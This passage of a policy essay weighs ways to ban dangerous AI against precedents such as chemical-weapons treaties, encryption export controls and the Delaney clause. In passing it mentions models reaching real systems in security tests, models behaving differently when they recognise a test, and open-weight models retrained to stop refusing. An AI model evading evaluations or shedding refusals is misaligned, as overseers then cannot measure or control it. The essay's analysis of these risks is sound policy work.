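No superintelligence exists to test, so the closest measurements are of some of the abilities it would need. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release and wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Very few people could do either, but doing both is still far from outperforming humans at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would.

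The other relevant measure is how well developers control their current models. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as using exposed passwords.

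If the fears about frontier AI are right, it could do more harm than any technology in the first table. But Vermeer points out that the dangers of nuclear war were concrete from early on. People had seen Hiroshima, and planners could describe a missile exchange in detail. When Vermeer wrote in 2024, catastrophic scenarios for AI lacked that rigour and clarity. Fear of the unknown might still lead to a ban, as it did with cloned babies, even though none existed.

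Superintelligence most resembles the banned technologies on trust, because no developer has demonstrated a way to control it. Ordinary AI might substitute for it by supplying many of the same benefits, such as new medicines, but supporters expect superintelligence to do things that nothing else could. No one uses it yet, though investors have put a great deal of money into companies trying to build it. The idea that people should stay in charge of machines is old, but no established rule forbids building machines more intelligent than people. The boundary of what counts as superintelligence is vague for the same reasons that the American and British bills are hard to interpret.

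### A dangerous model is also a useful one

Protocol IV bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people. A similar rule for AI might not cover any model, because a developer can truthfully say that it designed its model to write software and answer questions. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so both have the dangerous abilities. The public gets Fable, and approved organizations can get Mythos for security or medical research.

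The chemical weapons treaty deals with this problem by allowing toxic chemicals only in types and quantities that fit a peaceful purpose. A tonne of sarin, for example, is far more than research requires. AI models have no equivalent quantity to measure, since a single copy can serve both a hospital and a criminal. Regulators could instead control the service without banning the model, by checking who has access and which safeguards are switched on, as they do when they license a laboratory to keep anthrax.

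### Abilities nobody planned

Engineers build a model by running an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers or more, not by writing its abilities line by line, and then test the result to find out what it can do, as Scher and colleagues explain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models get larger.

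A law that punishes only the deliberate creation of a capability would miss the many that developers create unintentionally, while one that punishes any creation would convict people who couldn't have predicted the result. The American rules on risky virus research have the same weakness, because they require scientists to predict what an experiment will produce. But an AI developer can pause training at intervals to test the model, and delete it if necessary, whereas a virus may escape before anyone has finished studying it.

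### How long a lead lasts

Raschka's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months is based on general benchmark scores. The gap in hacking seems to be wider. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027.

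Astra's 91.5% refusal rate will be of little use then, because anyone who runs a model privately can retrain it not to refuse. A rule that covered closed models but not the release of open-weight ones would therefore give developers only months to fix software.

Governments have tried to stop software from spreading before. The United States restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, but free versions circulated anyway. American free speech protections also made the restrictions legally doubtful. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any plan that depends on controlling the distribution of software or of a model's trained parameters. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers could write encryption programs at home, whereas only organizations with a lot of money can train a leading model, though only one of them needs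 to release such a model for it to spread.

### Training is visible, copying is not

Training on that scale takes a large building full of chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues suggest finding such sites by tracking chip sales and electricity use, and through intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

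Another advantage is that most frontier developers are in two countries, the United States and China. Germ weapons had neither advantage, since many countries could make them in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

The advantage largely disappears once training is over. Someone can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, and the $50 of computing behind GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in would not stand out among a cloud company's ordinary sales. Scher and colleagues want chips that can prove whether they are training a new model or running an old one, but engineers have yet to develop reliable versions. Until they do, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Limits on computing are therefore much better at delaying new dangerous models than at containing a model that already exists.

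### Banning a harmful use

A law can forbid a harmful use of AI, a measured capability or an amount of computing power.

A ban on harmful uses of AI would resemble the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war but let armies keep it. Such a ban would leave useful work alone, require no agreement on how to test models, and fit the powers that police and courts already have. But making biological weapons and hacking hospitals are already illegal, and a further offence of using AI to do either would do little to deter someone already willing to commit those crimes.

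The Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons held in Europe during the Second World War partly because each side could retaliate. A government could threaten another government with retaliation, but not an anonymous hacker. Bans on use work better against companies and public bodies that can be identified and have something to lose, such as employers who want to read their workers' emotions. Such a ban could also work for automated AI research, which takes place inside a few well-known companies. A ban on using superintelligence would come too late, because it would still allow superintelligence to be built.

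### Banning a measured capability

The nearest precedent for a capability ban is the Delaney clause, under which a positive cancer test in animals automatically rules out a food additive. Such a rule targets the danger itself and applies before anyone is hurt. It also becomes stricter or looser as the tests change, even if nobody amends the law. By Anthropic's own assessment, a capability limit set at CB-1 would already outlaw its best models, while one set at CB-2 wouldn't.

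Companies currently set these thresholds themselves and can change them. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 developers signed safety commitments, and many companies have since published frameworks with thresholds (Jackson and colleagues). Anthropic's August risk report listed updated thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for such changes, since early definitions were rough, but a legal limit couldn't depend on the judgement of the company it restrains.

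Outside experts may also disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already passed the early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 hadn't passed a similar threshold. A court would need a clearer test before it shut down a product worth billions.

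Tests can miss a capability in several ways. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and Anthropic concedes that its models may do this more than it believes. Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing a model together with its tools and surrounding software, because a model that fails alone may succeed with better tools. A test can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

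Chance also affects test results, because each run is expensive and testers do only a few. If a model fails to break into a network in all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 92% chance of getting in at least once. A regulator would need about 300 failures in a row to be equally confident that the true rate was below 1%.

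Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The setup mistake in AISI's network made the task easier than its designers intended, and a ban based on that result alone would be open to appeal. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the 1989 asbestos ban because of faults in the analysis behind it, though nobody in the case doubted that asbestos was toxic.

### Banning an amount of computing

A limit on computing power works like the American ban on supersonic flight, which limited speed because regulators could measure it more easily than noise. Once engineers learned to keep sonic booms from reaching the ground, the ban forbade some harmless flights.

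A large model trained only to forecast the weather might exceed a computing limit despite being no use to a hacker, and as methods improve, a dangerous model might stay below it. An outdated limit on AI could therefore let through the dangerous models it was meant to stop, whereas an outdated rule in 1973 only lost airlines some business.

Companies can also use a large model's answers to train a small one, a technique called distillation. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their strongest models private and sell cheaper distilled versions. Training the small model might take far less computing than a legal limit allows, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to also count the computing used to train the large model.

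European and Californian law already use computing thresholds in a less drastic way, to decide which developers have to assess their models. A capability ban could use a threshold to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which are forbidden. Regulators would have fewer models to examine, and a harmless weather model would pass. A distilled model would still escape the ban if nobody was required to test it.
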